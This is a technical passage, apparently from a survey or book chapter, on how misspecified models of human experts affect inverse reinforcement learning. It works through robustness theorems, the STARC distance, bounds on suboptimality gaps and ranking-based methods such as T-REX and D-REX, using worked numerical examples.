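An expert's mistakes can reverse the inferred preference even when some reward fits the behaviour perfectly. Suppose the expert in the original two-state world has the rewards in the table, but out of habit takes Right 60% of the time in X, while still taking Right 95% of the time in Y. A Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 fits the choices in X with a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, in favour of Right, but the true gap is 1 in favour of Left. An agent that plans with the inferred reward always takes Right, for a return of 15 when γ = 0.9. The expert earns 16.3, so here a learner would do better to copy the expert than to infer its reward.

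Random error is less harmful. A Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 0.5 makes more mistakes than a model with β = 1 predicts, taking Left in X 62% of the time and Right in Y 82%. Fitting that model gives gaps of 0.5 and 1.5, half the true ones, but the inferred reward still ranks every policy correctly. The noisy models allow for random mistakes but cannot represent a mistake that favours one action whatever its value, so the inferred reward includes that mistake as a preference.

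More data makes this kind of error worse. Suppose the observer considers only two possibilities for X, a gap of 1 in favour of Left and a gap of 1 in favour of Right, and initially thinks them equally likely. Each choice of Right multiplies the odds of the second by e, and each choice of Left divides them by e. After 100 visits with 60 choices of Right, the odds against the truth are e²⁰ to 1, or about 500 million to one.

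### When a wrong model still gives the right reward

Skalse and Abate point out that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. Any model of a human expert will therefore be wrong to some degree, and the practical question is which errors it can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave this question a precise form. Let f be the behavioural model that the learner assumes and g the process that actually produces the expert's policy. Then f is robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

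1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
3. Every policy that g can produce, f can produce too.
4. f and g are different.

The first condition is the most important because it means that any reward the learner infers is equivalent to the expert's true reward. The second requires the learner to succeed when its model is correct, which excludes cases where g happens to avoid the behaviour that f cannot interpret. The third is policy realisability. The fourth only ensures that there is some misspecification.

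Two rewards are equivalent in a weak sense if they have the same optimal policies, and in a stronger sense if they rank all policies in the same order. Weak equivalence is enough for an agent that can plan perfectly.

If the second condition holds, the model f is robust to g exactly when g differs from f and g(R) = f(t(R)), where t replaces each reward with an equivalent one. For any true reward R, the third condition ensures that some reward t(R) produces the expert's policy under f, and the first ensures that t(R) is equivalent to R. So the expert may behave as if it had a different reward, as long as that reward is equivalent to the true one.

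### What the three standard models tolerate

The optimality model tolerates no misspecification. Suppose it treats every action the expert ever takes in a state as optimal there. Replacing R with a reward t(R) that has the same optimal policies leaves these sets of actions unchanged, so f(t(R)) always equals f(R), and no g other than f passes the test. For example, a Boltzmann-rational expert takes every action with positive probability, so the inferred reward makes all actions equally good, however rarely the expert takes some of them.

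The Boltzmann-rational model does much better. Skalse and Abate prove that it recovers the correct optimal policies if and only if the expert gives every action some probability and its most frequent actions in each state are the best ones. The inferred value of an action is log π(a|s)/β plus a constant for the state, so the most frequent action always has the highest inferred value. An expert who takes the best action 90% of the time in every state meets this condition (even though its mistakes do not depend on how much is at stake), but the expert with the habit in X does not.

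The inferred reward can be wrong even when the expert follows another standard model. In the earlier example of two rooms, suppose the room with one exit gives 0.1 more reward. A maximum causal entropy (MCE) expert with α = 1 and γ = 0.9 still picks the room with two exits 63% of the time. A learner that assumes the expert is Boltzmann-rational then wrongly infers that the room with two exits is better.

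The requirement that every action have a nonzero chance of being taken probably matters little. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat an action that never appears as a rare one.

Recovering the full ranking of policies is harder. The Boltzmann-rational model does so only if everything except β is correct. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ by potential shaping, next-state redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. The first two leave a Boltzmann-rational policy unchanged, and the third has the same effect as changing β, so a wrong β is the only error that preserves the ranking. For the same reason, the MCE model recovers the full ranking only if everything except α is correct.

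The value of β must also be the same in every state. For the expert who takes the best action 90% of the time, the inferred gap is log 9, about 2.2, in both X and Y. The inferred reward therefore gives "always Left" and "always Right" the same return, when their true returns are 5 and 15.

These theorems also require the learner to have the correct discount factor and transition probabilities. In 2023, Skalse and Abate thought small errors in either would probably have small effects, but they could not check this because, under their definition, two rewards are either equivalent or not.

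### A distance between rewards

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call a model ε-robust if it satisfies the same four conditions with "equivalent" replaced by "at most a distance ε apart".

The Euclidean distance between two tables of rewards does not work as a measure of how wrong the inferred reward is. It can be large between a reward and 100 times that reward, which rank all policies identically, and small between a tiny reward and its negative, which rank them in opposite order.

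The STARC distance avoids both problems. It first replaces each reward with the one whose entries have the smallest sum of squares, among all rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping and next-state redistribution. It then scales each replacement so that this sum is 1, unless the sum is 0. The STARC distance is half the Euclidean distance between the two results. It ranges from 0, when the rewards rank policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite order, which is the scale already used for disagreement between rewards.

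A small STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards limits the damage from using the wrong one. Suppose we switch from one policy to another whose return is at least as high under the inferred reward. The loss in true return, as a share of the range between the best and worst true returns, is at most a fixed multiple of the distance. If the distance is large, at least one such switch loses a large share of that range.

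In the original two-state world, the first step reduces each reward to two numbers: how much better Left is in X, and how much better Right is in Y. For the true reward, these are (1, 3). If θ is the angle between two such pairs, the STARC distance is sin(θ/2). The table compares four experts, with each reward inferred by assuming that the expert is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. The last column gives the true return of the policy that is best under the inferred reward.

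| Expert | Inferred gaps | STARC distance | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 0.5 | (0.5, 1.5) | 0 | 20 |
| Takes the best action 90% of the time | (2.2, 2.2) | 0.23 | 20 |
| Takes Right in X 60% of the time | (−0.4, 3) | 0.23 | 15 |
| Takes Left in Y 60% of the time | (1, −0.4) | 0.73 | 5 |

The second and third experts lead to equally large errors, but only the third makes the learner choose a worse policy. The distance measures disagreement over all policies, including those a good planner would never consider. The fourth expert has the same kind of habit as the third, but in the state where more is at stake.

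Skalse and Abate describe a distance of 0.5 as very large, and as typical of two rewards that are nearly perpendicular and so have little to do with each other. By their formula, perpendicular rewards are 0.71 apart. Any informative reward is 0.5 away from a reward that ranks all policies equally. An observer who ignored the data and always inferred a reward of zero would therefore never be more than 0.5 from the truth.

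### Small errors with large effects

Skalse and Abate first considered an expert whose policy differs slightly from what the model predicts. They proved that a model is robust to such differences exactly when rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. No continuous model has this property if the rewards are unrestricted. Both noisy models are continuous, so neither is robust in that case.

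This happens because very weak preferences hardly affect behaviour. With β = 1, gaps of 0.01 in X and 0.03 in Y lead the expert to take Left in X 50.25% of the time and Right in Y 50.75% of the time. Reversing both preferences changes these figures to 49.75% and 49.25%. Shifting each probability by 1.5 percentage points or less moves the inferred reward from one end of the STARC scale to the other.

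A lower limit on the gaps helps. If the observer knows that one action in X is better by at least 1, it also knows that the expert takes that action at least 73% of the time, so an error of a few percentage points cannot reverse the preference. A lower limit on the size of the whole reward table does not help, because adding a large constant to every entry can meet it without affecting behaviour. Very strong preferences cause a milder problem. Gaps of (10, 20) and (20, 10) are 0.32 apart, but under both the expert takes the better action more than 99.99% of the time.

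If the learner has the discount factor or the transition probabilities even slightly wrong, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible. For the discount factor, this holds in every environment where actions affect the next state. Both results apply to all three standard models, and to any other model whose predictions do not change under potential shaping (for the discount factor) or next-state redistribution (for the transition probabilities). Errors in the discount factor are hard to avoid because, as Skalse and Abate note, published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

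An example shows how this happens. Take the world where Left leads to X and Right leads to Y, and a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1, the rewards in the original table and a discount factor of 0.89. The learner assumes 0.9. Both of these rewards fit the expert's policy perfectly under the learner's model:

| Inferred reward | Left in X | Right in X | Left in Y | Right in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
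| First | 1.02 | 0 | 0 | 2.98 |
| Second | 1.02 | −180 | 200 | 22.98 |

The first reward is almost exactly right. The second differs from it by potential shaping with a discount factor of 0.9, so the large numbers cancel if the learner plans with 0.9. With the expert's real discount factor of 0.89, they don't cancel. Under the second reward, staying in X is then worth 9.2 and moving from X to Y permanently is worth 6.0, so an agent that plans with this reward stays in X and receives 1 per step, when it could receive 3 per step in Y.

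If the cancelling numbers are even larger, in either direction, the rewards that fit the data include two that are nearly 1 apart, so no reward can be much closer than 0.5 to both. If the learner both infers and plans with 0.9, the guarantee fails for the opposite reason, which is that the true reward might contain such large cancelling numbers.

The proof for transition probabilities works the same way, using next-state redistribution, so both proofs rely on extreme rewards when the learner's error is small. In the example, the large numbers must reach about 150 before the agent prefers to stay in X. With a discount factor of 0.899 instead of 0.89, they must be about ten times larger. Few people have preferences this extreme, but the theorems show that a nearly correct model does not provide a guarantee by itself, so any guarantee has to come from some assumption about the reward.

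### Bounds under stronger assumptions

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They describe the reward by a list of parameters θ and estimate θ by maximum likelihood. They measure error by the squared Euclidean distance between the estimates from the assumed model and the true one. They compare the models themselves using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts data from another.

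Their first theorem is that for any problem with continuous actions, any dataset and any assumed model, there is an expert who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small KL divergence in every state, but for whom the squared error is more than half the largest possible. The actions in the dataset are also the ones this expert is most likely to take.

The construction is artificial. In one example, the expert picks a number between 0 and 1 and behaves as the model predicts unless θ is below 0.001. When θ is below 0.001, the expert becomes a billion times more likely to pick numbers in a tiny interval around the number in the dataset. If the interval is narrow enough, the expert's overall behaviour barely changes, but the recorded action becomes overwhelming evidence for a very low θ. Hong and colleagues consider such experts unlikely to exist, because the experts' biases would have to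 match the data exactly.

Their second theorem excludes these experts by assuming that the policies are strongly log-concave in θ. This means that log π(a|s; θ), as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least some constant c > 0. Then

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)],

where θ̃ and π̃ are the inferred parameters and the assumed model, and θ* and π* are the true ones. The divergence is an average over the states that the expert visits, with both policies evaluated at θ*.

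With unlimited data, the curvature implies that the true parameters fit the data worse than the inferred ones, under the assumed model, by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖². This gap is at most the KL divergence, because no model predicts the expert better than the expert's own policy does.

The habit in X illustrates the bound. If the possible gaps range from −1 to 1, the Boltzmann-rational model has c = 0.197. The KL divergence between the expert's choices in X and the model's prediction is 0.24, so the error in the gap can be at most 1.56. The actual error is 1.41, so the bound is fairly tight here, but an error of 1.56 is large enough to change the sign of a true gap of 1.

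Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for two specific biases. For an expert with discount factor γ* and a learner who assumes γ̃, it is at most

2|A|R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest possible reward. For an expert with false beliefs about the transition probabilities, a similar bound grows in proportion to the largest error in those beliefs. These bounds can be very loose. With two actions, rewards up to 3 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the first gives 10.9, far more than the 0.24 that the habit causes in X.

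Skalse and Abate object that Euclidean distance is a poor measure of whether a reward is safe to use, that the assumption that the data single out one best-fitting reward is false in most real problems, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether strong log-concavity usually holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where it fails, and warn that someone who relied on the bound in such a case could unknowingly make a catastrophically bad inference. They also acknowledge that better measures of distance exist, and treat ambiguity in the reward as a separate problem.

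Their experiments support the hopeful view within a narrow range of rewards. In every case they tested, a small divergence between the expert and the model led to a small error in the inferred reward parameter θ. In three grid worlds, an agent could stop at a waypoint for a reward of 1 or walk to a distant goal for an unknown reward θ, and it moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The simulated experts either underestimated this risk or discounted the future too heavily. In the game Lunar Lander, θ was the position of the landing pad, and the experts either had false beliefs about the engine's power or had not finished learning to play.

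Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. To represent better and worse models of the players, the researchers mixed this policy with a near-optimal one in varying proportions. The inferred position became more accurate as the mixture got closer to the imitation policy. This is encouraging, but every improved model was made by adding more of the imitation policy itself, while a researcher who refines a theory of human behaviour might improve it in some respects and not in others. Each experiment also had only one unknown number, so large rewards that cancel could not arise.

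### Simulated biases

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied a wider range of mistakes. They produced biased experts by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. Changing the transition probabilities gives an expert that is too optimistic, or believes it has more or less control than it does. Changing the discount factor or the number of planning steps gives a short-sighted expert, and changing the rewards gives one that is more sensitive to losses than to gains.

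The first set of tests used 20 random environments with ten states and two actions. Three rewards were unknown, each with four possible values, giving 64 candidates. The observer computed the exact probability of each candidate from trajectories of up to 30 steps. The score was the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the observer gave to the true reward, so lower is better.

When the observer knew the expert's bias exactly, every type of bias except sensitivity to losses made the expert reveal more about its rewards than a perfectly rational expert did, for at least one strength of the bias. With 30 steps, a strongly optimistic expert was the most informative, followed by one that greatly underestimated its control over events and a Boltzmann-rational one with β = 10.

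A bias in the expert helps us infer the reward if it makes the expert's behaviour depend more on the reward. In one grid world, a rational expert always walks around a hole to reach a large reward, whether a smaller reward nearby is worth 1 or nothing. An expert who plans only five steps ahead goes to the smaller reward only if it is worth 1, so the expert's path reveals its value.

A driving simulation gave the same result. A car merged into traffic under one of four possible rewards, and the simulated driver planned three, five or seven steps ahead. The last column shows how well a second method, based on maximum likelihood, recovered the direction of the true reward, where 1 is a perfect score.

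| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 |

Guessing uniformly among four rewards gives a log loss of log 4, or 1.386, so the driver who planned furthest ahead revealed almost nothing about its reward. That driver merged in much the same way under all four rewards, while the others sometimes left the road to overtake if the reward for speed was high enough.

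These benefits disappeared when the observer wrongly assumed that the biased experts were Boltzmann-rational. Inference was then often worse than keeping the initial probabilities, as in the example of the 100 visits to X. Chan and colleagues found that the loss from this mistake was much greater than the differences between correctly modelled biases.

Even an imperfect model of the expert's bias helped the observer. In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength led to much better inferences than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness. The experts were all simulated, so the study shows how much a correct model of a bias improves the inferred reward, but not how easily an observer could obtain such a model for a real person.

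### Experts who act as if they had a nearby reward

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a bound on the loss from using the inferred reward, instead of the error in the reward itself. As noted earlier, the expert only has to follow the MCE policy for a substitute reward close to its true one. The substitute must be the same in every environment. Let ε be the expert's own suboptimality gap in the worst of the available environments, measured with the bonus for randomness included. The loss of an agent that plans with the inferred reward is then at most a constant multiple of

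(estimation error) + ε.

More data shrinks the first term but not the second. The paper summarises this as showing that the learned reward transfers as well as the expert does. This slightly overstates the result, because the proof gives ε a coefficient of about 16.

If the expert differs from the learner's assumptions only in how randomly it acts, the bound on ε is proportional to the square of the relative error in the assumed randomness. The theory does not cover experts who never act randomly. The learner can treat them as almost deterministic, but the constants in the bounds then become large.

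The assumption of a nearby reward is also strict. The distance between the two rewards can be at most 1/(ηBH(H + 1)), where η plays the same role as β, B limits the size of the features that describe the reward, and H is the number of steps. The paper's experiments used η = 20, B = 1 and H = 100, so the limit is about 0.000005, for rewards whose length can be up to 1. The same conclusion may hold for larger differences, but this theorem does not prove it.

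The assumption fits some mistakes better than others. An expert with a habit of going Right in X acts as if the reward for that action were about 1.4 higher than it is. If the habit persists in every environment, a single substitute reward describes it in all of them, though that reward is not close enough to the true one for the theorem to apply.

Impatience has a different effect, which depends on whether actions affect the future. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational expert has the rewards in the original table but a discount factor of 0.3, while the learner assumes 0.9 and knows that Right in X and Left in Y have zero reward. In the original world, where actions do not affect the future, the learner correctly infers rewards of 1 for Left in X and 3 for Right in Y. In the world where Left leads to X and Right leads to Y, it infers 1.90 and 2.10, because it attributes the expert's impatience to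 a higher reward for staying in X. An agent that starts in X and plans with these inferred rewards stays there and gets a true return of 10, while moving to Y would give it 27.

### Why both kinds of result are true

The pessimistic and optimistic theorems differ in which rewards they allow. Skalse and Abate fix the learner's error and then look for the worst reward, however extreme. Hong and colleagues first fix a family of rewards and then examine what happens as the model improves.

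The assumption of strong log-concavity separates them. Potential shaping does not change an expert's policy, so log π is constant in that direction, and a family that contains such changes has c = 0. The assumption therefore excludes the rewards that Skalse and Abate use for the discount factor, and it excludes redistribution for the same reason. It also limits how strong the expert's preferences can be, because c approaches 0 as the expert becomes almost deterministic. In the example with discount factors of 0.89 and 0.9, knowing that two of the four rewards are 0 rules out the second row of the table and leaves only the nearly correct first row.

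Skalse and Abate describe a version of their framework that uses such restrictions. Suppose the true reward belongs to some set of plausible rewards with probability at least 1 − δ, and the algorithm chooses from that set whenever it can. If the model is ε-robust within the set, the inferred reward is within ε of the true reward with probability at least 1 − δ. The set might contain only simple rewards, or only rewards that depend on a few features.

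Restrictions of this kind protect against small errors in the learner's model but do not correct large ones. Even if the observer knows every reward except the reward for taking Right in X, the expert who takes Right there 60% of the time still appears to prefer it.

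## Can the true reward be recovered from suboptimal experts?

Suboptimal experts can reveal a lot about the reward, but only if the observer knows something about how suboptimal they are. The observer might have a bound on each expert's suboptimality gap, a ranking of the demonstrations, or a model of each expert's noise. Even then, the true reward is rarely the only one that fits the evidence, and it can be ruled out if the observer's information is wrong.

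### A bound on the expert's gap

An expert who always takes Right in the original two-state world earns 1.5 per step, which is 0.5 less than the optimal policy. An observer who assumes exact optimality concludes that Right is at least as good as Left in X, and so excludes the true reward. Suppose the observer assumes instead that the expert's suboptimality gap is at most ε. The feasible rewards are then those that satisfy

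Σ (η^π′(s, a) − η^π(s, a)) R(s, a) ≤ ε for every other policy π′.

Setting ε to 0 gives the ordinary feasible set. A positive ε enlarges the set, which remains convex because the conditions are still linear in R.

In the example, let u be how much better Left is than Right in X, and w how much better Right is than Left in Y. Their true values are 1 and 3. Always taking Right costs u/2 per step if u is positive, and −w/2 per step if w is negative. A bound of 0.5 per step (or 5 in discounted return, with γ = 0.9) therefore means that

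max(u, 0) + max(−w, 0) ≤ 1.

The true reward only just satisfies this condition, so it remains a candidate. So do the zero reward and a reward under which Right is better than Left by 100 in X. The bound limits how suboptimal the expert can be, but it also allows the expert to be optimal.

Overestimating the gap is safer than underestimating it. Declaring a bound of 0.4 excludes the true reward, while declaring a bound of 2 keeps it but also admits many more false ones.

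*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) studies an expert whose gap lies between two known limits, L and U. A positive L rules out the zero reward, but it does not show where the expert went wrong. If both limits are 0.5 in the example, the true reward is consistent with them, but so is a reward with u = −3 and w = −1, under which the expert is right in X and wrong in Y.

### Adding suboptimal experts to an optimal one

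An optimal expert can show which actions are best, and suboptimal experts can then limit how much worse the other actions are. Poiani, Curti and colleagues analyse this combination in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They give the example of a racing team that can observe professionals, test drivers and newcomers. They assume the observer knows which expert is optimal and has an upper bound ξᵢ on how far each other expert's performance falls below the optimal expert's.

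The optimal expert's behaviour does not show the size of the penalties A(s, a), which measure how much worse each action is than the best one. Each suboptimal expert limits them through the constraint

Σ ηᵢ(s, a) A(s, a) ≤ ξᵢ,

where ηᵢ is that expert's occupancy measure. Poiani and colleagues require this to hold from every starting state.

In the running example, the optimal expert shows that u and w are not negative. For the usual start distribution, an expert who always takes Right, with a gap of 0.5 per step, shows that u is at most 1, and one who always takes Left, with a gap of 1.5 per step, shows that w is at most 3. If the observer knew that these gaps were exact, it could conclude that u = 1 and w = 3, and so learn the sizes of the preferences from the suboptimal experts.

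The benefit depends on how tight the bounds are. In an example from Poiani and colleagues, the two experts differ in a single choice between two actions, whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. A bound of 0.5 removes a quarter of the rewards that fit the optimal expert, and a bound of 0.1 would remove 81%. A suboptimal expert adds no information if it behaves exactly like the optimal one, or if the bound is 1/(1 − γ) or more, since no gap can be larger than that.

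Poiani and colleagues also show where a bound might come from. If an expert has the right reward but plans with a discount factor γ′ instead of γ, its gap is at most

2|γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)).

With γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.89, this bound is 1.8, out of a largest possible gap of 10. With γ′ = 0.8, it is 10 and therefore useless. The formula for an expert with false beliefs about the transition probabilities is even more sensitive: with γ = 0.9, it becomes useless once the expert may have misjudged a probability by 3 percentage points. These formulas therefore help only with experts who are very nearly right.

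Using more experts also requires more data. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, an earlier version of the same work, prove that estimating the smaller set is at least as hard, in the worst case, as estimating the set for the optimal expert alone. It can be much harder if the suboptimal experts choose some actions rarely. Let p be the smallest probability with which they take any of their actions, and let q be the largest bound divided by p. For some problems with S states and q below 1, reaching accuracy ε with probability 1 − δ takes a number of samples of order

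q²S log(1/δ)/(pε²).

When q is at most 1, sampling all states and actions equally is as efficient as any method can be, up to logarithmic factors.

### Doing without an optimal expert

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) construct the enlarged feasible set for each demonstrator, none of whom needs to be optimal, and keep only the rewards in all of these sets. Because doubling a reward doubles every gap, they fix the scale by requiring rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over all state-action pairs.

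This rule excludes the zero reward but not a positive constant reward, which satisfies any bound. The intersection is therefore never empty, so the observer gets no warning if the declared bounds are impossibly tight.

A linear program can test a reward without comparing policies one by one. It looks for state values v such that v(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)] for every state and action. These values are never below the optimal values. The reward belongs to the intersection if their average over starting states, times 1 − γ, exceeds each demonstrator's average reward by at most that demonstrator's bound.

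Each new demonstrator either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that a demonstrator shrinks it exactly when its declared bound is below the largest gap it has under any reward still in the set. They also give a simpler sufficient condition,

ε′ < m/n,

where ε′ is the new bound, n is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and m is the share of its discounted time that the new demonstrator spends on other pairs. To prove it, they consider a reward of 1/n for each pair already visited and 0 for the rest. Every earlier demonstrator is optimal under this reward, but the new one has a gap of m/n, so its bound rules the reward out.

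On this scale, the true rewards in the running example are 0.25 for Left in X and 0.75 for Right in Y. "Always Right" has a gap of 0.125 per step, and "always Left" has a gap of 0.375. If the observer sees "always Right" first, then n = 2, and m = 1 for "always Left". Any bound below 0.5 for the second demonstrator shrinks the set, so a bound of 0.375 shrinks it.

The smaller set still contains a reward function that gives 0.75 for Right in X and 0.25 for Left in Y. Both demonstrators have the same gaps under this reward as under the true one, so even knowing the gaps exactly cannot rule it out. Yet judged by the true reward, its optimal policy takes the worse action in both states and earns nothing.

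### Two recovery theorems

Kim and colleagues measure the remaining error by the truly optimal policy's largest gap under any reward in the set. Both of their recovery theorems assume that the declared bounds do not exclude the rewards the observer is looking for.

Their first theorem applies when the demonstrators come close to optimal behaviour. If d is a demonstrator's occupancy measure, rescaled to sum to 1, and d⋆ is that of the optimal policy, the error is at most

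‖d − d⋆‖₁ + ε.

The same holds for any weighted average of demonstrators, with their bounds averaged using the same weights. In the running example, a demonstrator who takes the better action 90% of the time in each state has a distance of 0.2 and a gap of 0.05, so the theorem limits the error to 0.25. The actual error is at most 0.056, and without demonstrations it could be 0.5.

The second theorem needs no demonstrator close to the optimum. It guarantees an error of at most δ if the demonstrators can rule out every reward R̃ under which the optimal policy has a gap above δ. For each such R̃, there must be a demonstrator and a reward R′ with three properties:

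- The optimal policy is optimal under R′.
- The demonstrator's gap under R′ is within δ of its declared bound, without exceeding it.
- The optimal policy's lead over the demonstrator is larger under R̃ than under R′.

Under R̃, the demonstrator then falls short of the true reward's optimal policy by more than the demonstrator's bound minus δ, and that policy falls short of the best policy under R̃ by more than δ. The demonstrator's total gap therefore exceeds its bound, which rules out R̃.

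The third property is hard to satisfy. Suppose R̃ is positive only for one action that the optimal policy never takes. The optimal policy earns nothing under R̃, so it cannot outscore any demonstrator. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee an error smaller than the largest share of time any policy could spend on such an action. In the two-state world that share is 0.5, so the theorem guarantees nothing there.

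### Choosing one reward from the set

Kim and colleagues reduce the remaining ambiguity by comparing the demonstrators with a baseline policy that the observer believes is much worse. They pick the reward that maximises the difference between the demonstrators' average return and the baseline's.

This rule can recover the true reward. Suppose the two-state world has a third action, Wait, which always gives zero reward. One demonstrator goes Left in X and waits in Y, while the other waits in X and goes Right in Y. Their gaps are 0.375 and 0.125. An incorrect reward of 0.75 for waiting in X and 0.25 for waiting in Y also fits these gaps. If the observer adds "always Wait" as the baseline, and so treats waiting as a failure to act well, the rule assigns reward only to Left in X and Right in Y. The two bounds then force these rewards to equal their true values, 0.25 for Left in X and 0.75 for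 Right in Y.

Kim and colleagues' experiments have a similar structure. The first used a 20 × 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that served as shortcuts. In one version, demonstrator k knew the first k portals, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal. Each demonstrator provided 100 trajectories of 40 steps, and the researchers declared a bound of 0.1 for every demonstrator. The table gives the optimal policy's gap under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

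| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Intersection | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Intersection | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Kim and colleagues attribute the third row to their second recovery theorem, but that theorem is too weak to explain it. An agent could walk to a central square and spend about 60% of its discounted time trying to use a portal that is not there, so the theorem cannot guarantee an error below about 0.6. The rule for choosing a reward probably explains much of the result.

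The second experiment used arithmetic problems that require one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "multiply". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote a placeholder for the others. The baseline used the placeholder every time. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers, and tested how often it preferred a correct answer to one with a single wrong tool name. It did so 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. A maximum entropy method averaged 32.3%, below the 50% that Kim and colleagues give for a constant reward. This test shows that the scores can identify good answers, but the researchers did not train a model to produce high-scoring answers.

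In practice, the observer may not know any bounds. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. This requires an independent way to recognise good performance, which may be what the observer hoped to learn.

### Scoring rewards instead of rejecting them

A feasible set excludes any reward that misses a bound, whether it misses by a little or a lot. Lazzati and colleagues show that this also makes the set hard to estimate when there are many states. In a simplified version of their argument, the agent chooses once between A and B, and in every state the reward is θ for A and 0 for B. An expert who always takes A is optimal for any θ of at least 0. If the expert takes B in even one state, only θ = 0 is feasible, so an observer who has not seen that state gets the wrong set. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, in the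 worst case, an observer must see the expert's choice in every state, whether the expert is optimal or suboptimal by an amount within known limits.

They propose scoring each reward by the expert's suboptimality gap under it, so that a lower score means a more compatible reward. With 1,000 equally likely states, the single exception raises the score of a positive θ only from 0 to θ/1000. In another example, an expert chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin and 1 for the cake has a score of 0.01, while a reward of 0 for the muffin and 1 for the cake has a score of 1. Neither reward is feasible for an optimal expert, but the first describes this expert much better.

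If the observer expects the expert's gap to lie between L and U, a reward's score is the distance from the expert's gap under that reward to this interval. For the expert who always takes Right, with L and U both set to 0.5 per step, the true reward scores 0 and the zero reward scores 0.5. If the observer wrongly sets both to 0.4, the true reward scores 0.1. The observer can still accept the true reward by allowing scores up to 0.1, but will then accept more false rewards too.

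To compute a score, the algorithm estimates the expert's return from its trajectories and the best possible return from separate exploration. If rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features, the number of expert trajectories it needs is at most of order

H³d log(1/δ)/ε²,

where H is the number of steps, up to logarithmic factors. The number of states does not matter.

Scores depend on the scale of the reward. Lazzati and colleagues also consider dividing the expert's return by the best possible return. Doubling every reward doesn't change this ratio, but adding a constant to every reward does. For "always Right", the ratio is 15/20, or 0.75. Adding 1 to every reward makes it 25/30, or 0.83.

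A reward with a good score may still be unsafe to optimise, because policies other than the expert's may also do well under it. Lazzati and colleagues give a sufficient condition for safety: every near-optimal policy under the inferred reward visits each state-action pair about as often as the expert does. If the expert is suboptimal, this condition ensures only that the learner does about as well as the expert.

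### Ranked demonstrations

A ranking requires no numerical bounds. T-REX, a method that Daniel Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts from trajectories ranked by quality and fits a reward that gives the better ones higher totals. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the method assumes that trajectory τ₂ ranks above τ₁ with probability

exp(R(τ₂)) / (exp(R(τ₁)) + exp(R(τ₂)))

and maximises the likelihood of the observed comparisons.

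The fitted reward can lead to better behaviour than any of the demonstrations. Suppose three demonstrators in the two-state world take the better action 50%, 60% and 70% of the time in both states, and get returns of 10, 12 and 14. The better demonstrators go Left in X and Right in Y more often. A reward for those two actions explains the ranking. Its optimal policy always takes them and gets a return of 20.

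A correct ranking can also be misleading. "Always Right" earns 15 and "always Left" earns 5, so an observer who sees only these two would rank "always Right" higher. A reward for Right in both states explains this ranking, but an agent that optimises it does no better than the best demonstrator. Consistent errors in a ranking push the reward in the wrong direction. Occasional errors do less harm, because the model allows for them and correct comparisons can outweigh them.

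D-REX (Brown et al., 2020) generates its own rankings. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, adds varying amounts of noise, and assumes that noisier behaviour is worse. This assumption fails if the demonstrator is worse than random. "Always Left" earns 5, while choosing at random earns 10, so D-REX would rank "Always Left" above random choice and learn to reward Left.

Kim and colleagues point out that the theory behind the two methods gives conditions for improving on the demonstrators, not for recovering the rewards that make the optimal policy optimal. They add that a ranking may not exist when demonstrators are equally good but specialise in different tasks.

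Comparisons between demonstrators can also supplement bounds if the observer knows a minimum margin for each. For example, if one demonstrator beats a second by at least 0.1 per step, and the second beats a third by at least 0.2, then the best and worst policies must differ by at least 0.3 per step, which rules out a constant reward.

### Estimating each demonstrator's noise

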